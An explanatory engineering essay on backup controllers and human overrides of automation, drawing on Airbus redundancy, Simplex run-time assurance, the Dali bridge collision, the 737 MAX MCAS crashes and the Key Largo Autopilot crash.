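On the A340-600, the flight control computers take over from one another in a set order. A primary computer, PRIM1, normally controls pitch. If it or one of its actuators fails, PRIM2 takes over through different hydraulic circuits, followed by the simpler secondary computers, SEC1 and SEC2. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel that run different software. When their results differ significantly, relays cut the computer's outputs so that a standby can take over almost at once. The standbys stay powered so that hidden faults show up before the standbys are needed.

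Boeing's 777 has a shorter sequence of normal, secondary and direct modes, with cables as a last resort. The crew can also select direct mode with a switch if they notice a fault that the computers have not detected.

### A simple controller that guards a complex one

The Airbus sequence responds mainly to failed equipment, while run-time assurance deals with a controller whose equipment works but whose behaviour nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common version, the Simplex architecture. An unverified complex controller does the normal work while a monitor checks whether the system is about to breach a safety limit. If it is, a verified decision module switches control to a simpler, verified safety controller. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system works this way, and its safety controller performs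 a fixed roll and pull.

Deciding when to switch to the safety controller is the difficult part. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every safety limit now, from recoverable states, from which the safety controller can keep satisfying them. A car travelling at 20 m/s one metre from a wall is in an admissible state, because it has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. The system has to switch while the state is still recoverable.

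Suppose the safety controller only brakes, at 6 m/s². From 20 m/s, a car needs *v*²/(2*a*) = 400/12, or 33.3 metres, to stop. If the decision module checks ten times a second, it also has to allow for what the complex controller might do before the next check. At worst, the car accelerates at 3 m/s² for that tenth of a second, covering 2.0 metres and reaching 20.3 m/s. It then needs 34.3 metres to stop, so the module should switch as soon as the gap falls below about 36.4 metres. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the same kind of check, which predicts what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller then took over.

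The guarantee depends on the assumed braking. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the car needs 66.7 metres to stop, and if it switches at 36.4 metres it will hit the obstacle at almost 50 km/h. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on the whole approach, because the switching rule is only as good as the description of the states from which the backup can recover. Designers can always assume the worst road, but then the safety controller will constantly interrupt on dry roads. They can also recalculate as conditions change, which takes computing power and requires a reliable measure of how slippery the road is.

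The backup does not always have to be simple. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the backup is safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions. A related method calculates the backup's path in real time and keeps the latest safe path in reserve.

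Both methods work only if the checks run correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the decision module runs on the same processor as that controller and the processor freezes, the car loses both the controller and the protection.

### How much independence is worth

If a vehicle has three fallback layers that fail independently, each once in 100 demands, all three fail together once in a million demands (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

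If 10% of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a dead power supply, that shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The remaining failures are independent and have probability 0.009 in each layer, so they disable all three layers with probability 0.009³, or about 0.0000007. The total probability of losing all three is about 0.001, or one in a thousand, which is about a thousand times higher than if all failures were independent.

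| Number of layers | All fail, with no shared cause | All fail, with 10% of failures shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When the layers share a cause of failure, the third and fourth add almost nothing. Reducing the shared fraction from 10% to 1% would help far more, and the chance of all three layers failing in a three-layer system would then be about one in 9,900. The 10% is an assumption, and the true figure varies between systems and is hard to measure because total failures are rare. A figure of one in a million therefore cannot be taken at face value until the designers have explained why the layers would not fail together.

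A shared cause has disabled identical computers on Airbus aircraft at least twice. Traverse and colleagues report that an A320 lost both of its main elevator and aileron computers in flight after the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose. One batch contained a component that could not tolerate the full specified temperature range. On an A340, an unusual fault in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers, until a reset restored them. Traverse and colleagues treat both cases as proof that it is valuable to have secondary computers of a different design.

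Making redundant systems different from one another takes deliberate effort. Airbus used to let separate teams choose their electronic parts independently, but as the number of suppliers shrank, the teams became more likely to pick the same parts, so they now agree to use different ones. On the A380, Lelaie explains, the primary and secondary computers also run different software, so that a bug in one type does not affect the other, and a separate backup module takes over if all six computers fail. Engineers also calculated where fragments of a burst engine might fly, to check that the fragments could not cut every electrical and hydraulic supply at once. Kröger and Brettin draw the same lesson from nuclear power, where adding identical emergency generators could not achieve extremely low failure rates, and plants needed diesel generators of different designs.

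### The blackouts on the Dali

The container ship Dali had a lot of spare equipment when it left Baltimore on 26 March 2024, but much of it depended on shared supplies or on someone pressing a button. *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, reconstructs the accident almost second by second. Two diesel generators fed a high-voltage switchboard. One of two transformers carried power from there to a low-voltage switchboard, which supplied the lights and the pumps for steering, engine cooling and fuel.

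At 01:25:00, a signal wire lost its connection. A label band over the collar at its tip had kept the wire from going fully into its terminal block. The transformer's breaker opened and the low-voltage board lost power. The ship was moving at 8.9 knots, and its bow was about 975 metres from the Francis Scott Key Bridge.

The other transformer still worked and would have restored power within about ten seconds if the breakers had been in automatic mode. They were in manual mode, which neither the rules nor the company's procedures prohibited, so an electrician had to find the problem in near darkness and close the breakers by hand. This took 58 seconds, which the NTSB judged timely.

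By then the main engine had stopped. Its safety system shut it down eight seconds into the blackout, when the cooling water lost pressure. The bridge crew could have cancelled the shutdown by pressing a button within six seconds of the alarm, but the NTSB thought this unrealistic with so many other alarms sounding. Even the ten-second transformer changeover would have come too late to keep the engine running. The shutdown protected the engine but endangered the ship, because a rudder works poorly at low speed without the propeller pushing water past it.

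The emergency generator should have supplied power within 45 seconds but took 70. It could not start until a switch signaled that its radiator damper, a flap that controls the flow of cooling air, was open. The NTSB thinks the switch probably failed to send that signal in time. The NTSB describes an alternative in which the generator starts as the damper opens, and an alarm alerts the crew if the damper sticks.

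At 01:27:04, the power failed again. Both running generators received their fuel through a single flushing pump designed for cleaning the pipes. The proper fuel pumps had spares and would have restarted automatically when power returned, but the flushing pump had no spare, and someone had to go down two decks to restart it. Without enough fuel pressure, both generators slowed down and the power management system disconnected them. A standby generator restored high-voltage power within three seconds, but the low-voltage board had no power for another 29 seconds, until the electrician closed the other transformer's breakers.

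The crew had relied on the flushing pump for at least seven months. The proper pumps and their pipes held a different fuel and possibly bacterial growth, and cleaning them would have taken days. Synergy, which operated the ship, was in contact with it daily and inspected it twice a year, but its managers did not realise how the crew were using the pump. The day before, in port, the same pump had failed to restart after a blackout, which caused a second blackout. While restoring power that day, the electrician switched from the transformer that the ship had used for months to the one with the loose wire.

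The NTSB found that the proper fuel pumps would probably have prevented the second blackout. Setting the breakers to automatic would not have prevented either blackout, but would have given the crew more time. The NTSB recommended that Synergy set the breakers to automatic except during maintenance, use the fuel pumps as designed, and stop engines of this type from shutting down because of low cooling-water pressure.

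With the engine off, the crew could not reach a safe state. The pilot ordered an anchor dropped when the ship was about 460 metres from the bridge, but a crewman could not release the brake at first, and the chain began to run only ten seconds before the impact. The NTSB doubts that an immediate release would have made much difference. The bow thruster had lost power, and it worked only below 5 knots anyway. The nearest tug that answered was 16 minutes away. Two tugs had helped the ship leave the dock but left about 17 minutes before the blackout, as was normal in Baltimore. Keeping a suitable escort tug until the ship had passed the bridge might have provided another fallback, but someone would have had to arrange it beforehand.

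The ship hit a bridge pier at 01:29:09, at 6.4 knots, and the main spans collapsed. Fifty-nine seconds after the first blackout, the pilot had asked for the bridge to be closed, and police stationed there for roadworks stopped the traffic 48 seconds before the impact. Nobody warned the seven road workers and the inspector on the bridge. Six of the workers died. The NTSB concluded that if the workers had been warned at about the same time as the police, they might have had time to drive to a part of the bridge that stayed standing.

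## Building a hard-wired override

A hard-wired override has to work even when the software it overrules has failed. An engineer can check this by tracing the path from the person's hand to the actuator (the motor, valve or brake that does the physical work) and asking at each point whether that software could block the command.

### From the hand to the actuator

The table follows that path for a stop button on a small driverless shuttle.

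| Point on the path | How the override could fail | Usual remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Button | The contacts stick together | Contacts that the button forces apart |
| Signal | A wire breaks, or the signal shares the driving computer's network | A separate wire that always carries current |
| Decision | Software has to read the button and act on it | A relay (an electrically operated switch) with no software |
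| Power | The brake needs the supply that has just failed | A separate supply, or a spring |
| Actuator | The brake itself jams | A second brake |
| Indication | A light shows only that someone pressed the button | A sensor on the motor or its supply |

A button that looks hard-wired fails this check if its wire runs to the driving computer, which then has to cut the motor. If the computer freezes, the button does nothing.

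The override also has to act at the fault or downstream of it. In September 2022, the pitch trim wheel of a Hawaiian Airlines A330 began moving rapidly on its own. The first officer disconnected the autopilot, but the wheel kept moving, according to AeroInside's *Hawaiian A332 at Los Angeles on Sep 22nd 2022*. The trim motor had failed, and BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A330 registered N393HA operated by Hawaiian* notes that the crew's displays showed no failure message. Two control paths that share an actuator have a similar weakness. UK AAIB's *Final Report E170 (G-CIXW), en-route SW of Birmingham UK, 7 June 2021* (2022) describes how an Embraer lost both its primary and secondary pitch trim, probably because water had jammed the trim actuator, and the pilot flew on with both hands on the yoke.

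Most stop circuits work by interrupting a current. A small current runs constantly through the button and holds closed a relay that supplies power to the motor. If someone presses the button or a wire in the loop is cut, the current stops, the relay springs open and the motor loses power.

In the opposite design, which sends a current to stop the machine, a broken wire goes unnoticed until somebody presses the button. If the wire breaks once in ten years on average and a technician tests the button once a year, each break lasts about six months before anyone finds it, so the button doesn't work about 5% of the time. The interrupting design avoids this but stops the machine needlessly once in ten years on average. A factory can accept that, but an aircraft can't lose a function it needs to stay in the air because of one broken wire. An aircraft designer may therefore prefer to send a current,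 and to run a weaker test current through the wire to find breaks early.

Relay contacts can also weld together. If two relays in series each fail to open once in 1,000 demands, both would fail together only once in a million, barring a common-cause failure. The circuit has to check each relay separately, or the first failure stays hidden and only the second relay can break the circuit.

The more harm accidental use of a control would do, the more it needs a physical guard, such as a hinged cover or a recessed button. A shuttle's stop button hardly needs one, but a switch that shuts down an aircraft engine does.

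The person then needs to know whether the override has worked. The best indication comes from whatever the override acts on. In the Boeing 737 MAX, large trim wheels beside the pilots turn whenever the electric trim runs, so the crew can see and hear when the trim stops. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, 2022), Ethiopia's final report on the crash of flight 302, also describes the signals that the autopilot has disconnected. A red light flashes and a warning sounds for at least two seconds, even if the pilot cancels it sooner.

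### Stop categories and the emergency stop

Factory engineers have had standards for stopping machines for decades. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. In category 0, as Schneider Electric explains, the actuators lose power immediately and the machine comes to an uncontrolled stop. In category 1, the actuators keep power until the machine has stopped under control, and then lose it. In category 2, the machine stops under control and the power stays on.

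The table shows how the categories apply to three machines. The assumed deceleration of a car is 0.5 m/s² when coasting and 4 m/s² when braking.

| Category | Factory machine | Car at 100 km/h | Multirotor drone in flight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: cut power at once | A conveyor halts almost immediately | Coasts for 56 seconds and about 770 metres | Falls |
| 1: stop, then cut power | A saw brakes its blade, then loses power | Brakes to a halt in about 97 metres, then loses drive power | Lands, then stops its rotors |
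| 2: stop and keep power | A robot arm holds its load still | Stands with steering and brakes powered | Hovers |

A category 0 stop needs the least equipment, but it is the slowest way to stop anything with a lot of momentum. A category 1 stop relies on the drive to do the braking, so engineers usually add a timer that cuts the power after a set delay, even if the drive fails to respond. An emergency stop may use category 0 or category 1. According to *Stop Categories*, a blog post on the standards, category 2 is not allowed for emergency stops, and the power it leaves on exposes people to the associated hazards.

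ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, adds rules about the control itself. A single human action must trigger the stop, a rule already present in an early edition (ISO, 1996). According to Leuze, an industrial sensor maker, the current standard also requires a device that people recognise without thinking, a red actuator on a yellow background, and a stop that covers the entire machine unless that would cause hazards. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006) also covers mechanical latching, which keeps the button in after someone presses it, and manual reset, which releases the button and permits a restart but must not cause one.

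The standards treat an emergency stop as a backup. The Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* uses the standards' term, "complementary protective measure", which means that the machine should already be reasonably safe without the stop. This principle applies to vehicles better than the red button itself does.

### Cutting power in a moving vehicle

Cutting the power suits a factory machine because the danger usually comes from the power, and a stationary machine rarely hurts anyone. *Stop Categories* notes that even in a factory, a vertical axis may drop its load when the power is cut, unless a mechanical brake holds it.

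Most of the danger in a moving car comes from its momentum, which a total power cut would not remove. The cut would also disable the steering assistance, much of the brake assistance and the lights. A better override disconnects the drive and the automation's steering commands and leaves the driver in control of everything else. On a ship, the Dali's engine protection amounted to a category 0 stop, an immediate power cut, in a narrow channel.

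A cut-out switch can suddenly release forces that were in balance. In March 2023, the crew of a Challenger 300 business jet saw several trim warnings, including one indicating that the autopilot was holding the nose down. They chose a checklist that began by switching off the stabiliser trim. The switch also disconnected the autopilot, and the jet immediately pitched up, reaching 3.8 g, then −2.3 g, then 4.2 g, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. A passenger died. FlightGlobal reports that the investigators, in their final report, blamed the crew for choosing the wrong checklist, among other errors. Even so, a cut-out that can do this much harm when a crew picks the wrong checklist is itself a hazard. The crew would have needed to take hold of the controls and expect a jolt before touching the switch.

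### Ending a drone's flight

When nobody is on board an aircraft, the override can go further and end the flight. A flight termination system stops a drone's motors, and sometimes releases a parachute, when the drone is about to leave its permitted area. European rules for drones of classes C5 and C6 require a means of termination that is independent of the automatic flight control and guidance system, forces the drone down and prevents it from flying sideways under power. In practice, the termination system needs a separate receiver, a separate battery and a direct way to cut the motors, because a command sent through the autopilot will fail if the autopilot does.

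If a drone's motors stop in flight, a parachute reduces the harm to anyone it hits but enlarges the area where it could land. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses its motors at a height of 100 metres while flying at 15 m/s falls for 4.5 seconds, travels another 68 metres and hits the ground at nearly 170 km/h. Under a parachute that lowers it at 5 m/s, it lands far more gently but takes 20 seconds, during which a wind of 8 m/s carries it 160 metres.

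Choosing between interrupting a signal and sending one to trigger the override is harder for a drone. A receiver that stops the motors whenever it loses its radio signal will work even if the transmitter fails, but it will also bring down a working drone during brief interference. Waiting two seconds before stopping the motors prevents shutdowns from shorter gaps, but a drone flying at 15 m/s travels 30 metres in that time, so the operator needs that much more empty ground.

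### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In both, a faulty sensor led software to push the nose down repeatedly. The Ethiopian crew used the hard-wired override, which worked as designed, but they still lost control.

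The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that sets the aircraft's trim (the pitch it holds when the pilot isn't pushing or pulling the control column). Boeing added MCAS to make the column feel heavier as the aircraft neared a stall. It ran only in manual flight with the flaps up, when the measured angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

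According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, MCAS turned the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second for up to 9.3 seconds, or about 2.5 degrees in all. Pilots could stop it at once with the electric trim switches under their thumbs, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go if the sensor reading was still high. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim the aircraft fully back to neutral each time.

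On all 737s, pulling the column back interrupts nose-down electric trim. MCAS had to trim nose-down when the pilot was pulling, so the MAX disabled that interruption while MCAS was active. Pulling back, a pilot's natural reaction, therefore no longer stopped the stabiliser.

Two cut-out switches remained. On the previous generation of 737, one disconnected the automatic trim and the other disconnected the pilots' thumb switches, so a crew could shut out the computer and keep the electric motor. On the MAX, moving either switch cut power to the motor, a change also recorded in the Wikipedia article *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*. The crew no longer had to work out which source was at fault, but they were left with only a hand-turned wheel connected to the stabiliser by cables.

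Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* notes that this assumption followed accepted certification standards. MCAS as delivered moved the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and could complete a full activation in ten. According to Fortune (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in 2012 and concluded that the situation could be "catastrophic".

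The Ethiopian crew had other problems from the start. Just after take-off, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The captain's column began to shake, warning of a stall, and kept shaking almost to the end of the flight. His speed and altitude displays were also wrong. A message that the two sensors disagreed should have appeared, but a software error had tied it to an optional display that the airline had not bought. The House committee adds that Boeing had rejected an indicator light for MCAS.

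The table gives times from the first MCAS activation. The stabiliser scale is in units of one degree, and a lower number means more nose-down trim. The aircraft took off with the trim at about 5.6 units.

| Time | Event | Stabiliser afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | MCAS trims nose-down for nine seconds | 2.1 |
| 14 s | The captain trims nose-up for two seconds | 2.3 |
| 22 s | MCAS activates again | 0.4 |
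| 28 s | The captain trims nose-up for nine seconds | 2.3 |
| 38 s | The crew use the cut-out switches | 2.3 |
| 43 s | MCAS sends a third command, with no effect | 2.3 |
| 1 min 47 s | The first officer offers to try the trim wheel, and finds that it isn't working | 2.3 |
| About 3 min 10 s | The crew switch the electric trim back on and make two very short nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 3 min 21 s | MCAS activates for the fourth time | 1.0 |
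| 3 min 44 s | The recording ends in a steep dive | – |

The cut-out stopped MCAS but froze the stabiliser well short of neutral. For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (about 420 newtons) to keep the nose up. The engines stayed near take-off thrust, and the speed passed the aircraft's limit of 340 knots.

### Why the trim wheel would not turn

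Pulling the column deflects the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser, and the air then presses on the stabiliser's mechanism. The trim wheel has to work against that load. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim report* (2020) describes tests on a Boeing rig that reproduced the forces. With the aircraft in trim, turning the wheel took about 9 pounds of force on the ground, 15 at 250 knots and 21 at 340 knots. The air's contribution therefore doubled from about 6 pounds to 12 between the two speeds, roughly as expected if it rises with the square of the speed.

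At 340 knots and 1.5 units out of trim, turning the trim wheel took 30 to 40 pounds of force, and nobody could do it with one hand. Flight 302 was about 2.5 units out of trim, which was more than the rig could simulate. Returning to neutral trim would have taken about 40 turns of the wheel.

Flying more slowly would not have helped much. In a separate simulator test with the stabiliser at 2.5 units, pilots could not move the wheel at 250 or 300 knots. At 220 knots they could barely move it, and they would have needed about 65 turns because the aircraft needs more nose-up trim at low speed. Older 737 manuals described another method, in which the pilots briefly stop pulling to take the load off the stabiliser and crank the wheel while the nose drops. The method loses height, and this crew were only about 1,500 feet above the airfield when they cut the trim.

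The pilots' best option was to hold the thumb switches, which still worked before the cut-out, until the column felt light, and only then use the cut-out. This would have left the aircraft almost in trim. Boeing's instructions after the Lion Air crash mentioned this as an option but did not require it. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports the NTSB's view that appropriate crew management, using the procedures of the time, would have allowed a recovery. It also reports that regulators had ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but had not required formal training.

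The override worked only if the crew did two things in the right order, within seconds, while the column shook and the displays disagreed. The NTSB may well be right that a recovery was possible, but these are demanding conditions for a control meant to be simple and dependable.

### What changed before the MAX flew again

According to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*, the MAX stayed grounded worldwide for 20 months. US regulators cleared it in November 2020, and most of the changes to the aircraft made the override less necessary. MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to control the pitch with the column alone.

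Boeing also made the disagreement message work on every aircraft and separated some of the trim wiring, so that damage in one place was less likely to start the motor by itself. Pilots had to train in a simulator, including on the trim wheel. Under the revised checklist, they were to control their speed to reduce the load on the stabiliser, and both pilots could turn the wheel together.

The cut-out switches still disconnect all electric trim, and the manual trim wheel is as hard to turn as before. Boeing and the regulators addressed this by keeping the aircraft out of conditions in which the wheel is too hard to turn. That seems sensible, but the manual backup is still weak against a trim runaway from some other cause if the crew are slow to stop it.

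### What a hard-wired override costs

The biggest drawback of a hard-wired override, as the 737 and Challenger accidents show, is that cutting off a faulty function often removes something useful too. An override that disconnects only the faulty part avoids this, but the crew have to diagnose the fault before they can choose the right switch.

Every guard against accidental use of the override also slows down deliberate use. Separate cables, batteries and actuators add weight, which matters much more on a drone than on a ship. They also need maintenance, and a maintenance mistake can make the control itself dangerous. *Reversed Trim Switch Nearly Stalls E175!* (Georgilidakis, 2022) describes an Embraer whose crew nearly lost control in 2019 because of a reversed trim switch.

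People also get little practice with a control that they may never need. The first officer of flight 302 had 361 flying hours, and the captain had more than 8,000, including 103 in the MAX. A yearly test can show that a switch works, but not that a frightened person will find it, use it in the right order and have the strength for the steps that follow.

### Cars without a steering column

In a conventional car, a steel column joins the steering wheel to the front wheels, so a driver with enough strength can steer even when the electronics have failed. A steer-by-wire car replaces this link with sensors that measure the steering wheel's position and motors that turn the front wheels. The Infiniti Q50, on sale from 2013, kept a column as a backup, with a clutch that reconnected it if the electronics failed.

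Newer designs, such as the Tesla Cybertruck, the NIO ET9 and some versions of the Lexus RZ, have no steering column and rely instead on duplicated electronics, typically two sets of sensors, motor windings or motors, computers and power supplies. Mercedes-Benz, which announced steer-by-wire for 2026, described a further backup that would change the car's direction by turning its rear wheels and braking individual wheels if the front steering failed completely.

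Duplication works only if the car stops soon after the first failure. Suppose that each of two independent steering channels fails on average once in 100,000 hours. If the car stops within six minutes of losing one, it loses both about once in 50 billion hours. If the driver ignores the warning and drives for another 100 hours, the risk is 1,000 times higher. The car therefore needs a fallback that limits further driving as well as a warning light.

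Steer-by-wire also changes how a driver overrules the automation. The driver's command and the automation's command both reach the motors as electronic signals, and software chooses between them. Engineers can make that software small, run it on a separate computer and give the driver's sensors their own wiring, so that a fault in the driving software cannot block the driver's steering commands. This gives the driver considerable independence, but the override isn't strictly hard-wired because it still depends on software. Most production cars still have a hydraulic link between the pedal and the brakes, which leaves braking as the driver's only hard-wired way to intervene.

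## Building an intuitive override

Most intuitive overrides, apart from the hydraulic brake pedal, depend on software to infer from the movement of a wheel or pedal whether the person meant to take over. Under UNECE Regulation 171, any temporary intervention using the brakes, accelerator, transmission or steering counts as an override, but people also move all of these controls by accident.

### Telling a command from a bump

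The brake is the easiest input to interpret. Drivers rarely press it without wanting to slow down, so the software can cancel the cruise control after a very small movement. Pressing the accelerator is more ambiguous, because the driver may want a little more speed, want to take over completely, or have mistaken the pedal for the brake. Steering is even harder to interpret, because a supervising driver is often supposed to keep both hands on the wheel, so the sensor always measures some force, and potholes add more.

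Cars usually measure steering input as torque, the force at the rim multiplied by the wheel's radius. On a wheel with a 19 cm radius, a pull of 50 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag, produces 9.5 N·m. The software filters this signal to reduce the effect of brief spikes, then compares the result with a threshold.

When a simple filter smooths a steady pull of force *F*, its output rises as *F*(1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)), where *τ* is the filter's time constant. The output reaches a threshold *θ* after *τ* × ln(*F*/(*F* − *θ*)) seconds, or never if *F* is no larger than *θ*. The table uses a time constant of 0.1 seconds and illustrative forces.

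| Threshold | A jolt of 60 N lasting 0.03 s | A steady pull of 25 N | A hard pull of 60 N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 N | Disengages the system by accident | Override after 0.05 s | Override after 0.02 s |
| 20 N | No effect | Override after 0.16 s | Override after 0.04 s |
| 40 N | No effect | No override | Override after 0.11 s |

With the 10 N threshold, a pothole can hand steering to the driver without warning. A driver who pulls steadily at 25 N has to work against the steering motor for as long as the pull lasts if the threshold is 40 N. The 20 N threshold handles all three inputs well, but only because the pothole's jolt is so short. However long the software waits, it cannot distinguish a knee resting on the rim with a force of 25 N from a deliberate pull. It needs other evidence, such as data from a touch sensor in the rim or a camera that checks where the driver is looking.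 At 30 m/s, the vehicle also travels another 15 metres for every extra half-second the software waits.

In the break-even rule, a low threshold raises *f*, the chance of a wrongful override, and a high threshold lowers *h*, the chance that the person corrects an error. The right threshold depends on what the person was doing. A light touch should be enough when the driver is already watching the road, because an accidental release is then only a nuisance, but the same release could leave nobody steering if the driver is watching a film.

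Published figures are scarce. A 2016 draft of the UN steering rules would have required manufacturers to suppress "excessive" steering intervention, without defining the term. OICA's *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016), from the international carmakers' association, called for objective thresholds instead. The UN rules for lane-keeping systems now cap the force needed to override the steering at 50 N, though manufacturers can set it much lower. Overriding the F-16's collision avoidance system takes more force, about 85 N, but F-16 pilots are trained, and they are cancelling a manoeuvre meant to prevent a crash.

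### Letting go of the controls

Once the input passes the threshold, the software can cut the steering motor's torque instantly or fade it out. Suppose the motor is applying 3 N·m to the left and the driver is pulling with 5 N·m to the right, for a net 2 N·m to the right. If the motor cuts out instantly, the net torque jumps to 5 N·m, and the driver may swerve before easing off. Fading the motor out over a few tenths of a second avoids the jerk, but the driver has to work against the motor for longer, which is dangerous if it was steering towards an obstacle.

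The software also has to determine how much control to release and for how long. A full release ends all assistance until the driver switches it back on. A suspension lasts only as long as the driver's input, as when cruise control returns to its set speed after the driver lifts off the accelerator. In a partial override, one function stops while another continues.

Partial override is useful because a driver who speeds up to overtake may still want help staying in the lane, and would be unpleasantly surprised to lose it at that moment. But partial override changes the driver's job without changing much that the driver can see or feel. UNECE notes in Regulation 171 that a level 2 system drops temporarily to level 1 when it controls only the steering or only the speed. The regulation also separates "active" operation from two kinds of standby, in which the system is on but is not controlling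 anything. A driver who remembers switching the system on could easily mistake standby for active operation.

This is a common cause of mode confusion, in which a person is wrong about what the automation is doing or who is in control. The table shows some plausible designs and the mistake each makes more likely.

| Driver's input | What stops | What continues | Likely mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
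| Presses the accelerator | The speed limit, and perhaps automatic braking | Steering | "The car will still stop for obstacles" |
| Turns the wheel | Steering | Speed control | "I have switched everything off" |
| Brakes briefly | Speed control | Steering, in some cars | "The car will speed up again by itself" |

Carmakers do not all design overrides the same way, so a driver who has learned one car can be wrong about the next. While developing Regulation 171, UN experts saw a need for a common standard covering, among other things, how drivers override assistance systems.

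### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, on a barely lit two-lane road. He had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 system, which combined cruise control with automatic steering. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) separates the facts both sides accepted before the trial from those they disputed.

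Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that road. McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62 mph (100 km/h). This overrode the 45 mph limit for as long as he held the pedal down, but Autopilot stayed engaged and kept steering. He never pressed the pedal more than 20% of the way down.

After six seconds of this kind of override, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. McGee's car displayed it about 66 seconds before the crash. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it neither braked nor sounded a warning. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the impact. At 62 mph, the car covers 46 metres in that time. Even if McGee had reacted instantly and braked hard, at 8 m/s², he would have needed about 48 metres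 to stop.

The car ran through the intersection and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was badly injured.

Pressing the accelerator therefore overrode the speed limit but left automatic steering on. The two sides disagreed about whether it also disabled the rest of Autopilot's speed control and the automatic emergency braking, a separate function that can work at up to 90 mph.

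McGee's statements suggest that he was confused about the mode. He told police that he had been "driving on cruise", although his foot had been overriding the cruise control for at least half a minute. He later testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, but also that he knew it was his job to watch the road and stop at signs. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings thought he had grown complacent, and conceded that she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. Both of the plaintiffs' experts accepted that a distracted driver might have had the same crash in an ordinary car.

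Autopilot had already locked McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention. He typically restarted it within a few minutes by stopping and shifting into Park and back into Drive.

Tesla treats the driver's press on the accelerator as a decision to drive. According to NPR (2025), the company said the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot because a distracted driver had overridden it. In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that none would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. Emergency braking at the time reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. Extending it to objects outside the lane would have caused more braking for hazards that did not exist. The car had detected the Tahoe only in "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not brake or steer.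 Tesla also pointed out that the sensors had detected McGee's hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three defects that the plaintiffs alleged. They said the car should have refused to run Autopilot on that kind of road, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber replies that ordinary buyers would not expect a car to take back control from someone who is steering and accelerating.

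Tesla's argument about braking is strong when the driver is watching the road, because a car that brakes while the driver is deliberately pressing the accelerator can cause a crash. The argument applies less well to what McGee did. His foot on the pedal and hand on the wheel showed only that someone was in the seat, but the system treated them as signs that he was in charge. A more cautious design could have checked the driver's attention again after a long override of the speed control, instead of displaying one message and continuing to steer for another minute.

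In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports damages of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs responded in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about its safety. The appeal was still undecided on 9 November, when Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported that Tesla was urging the court to throw out the verdict.

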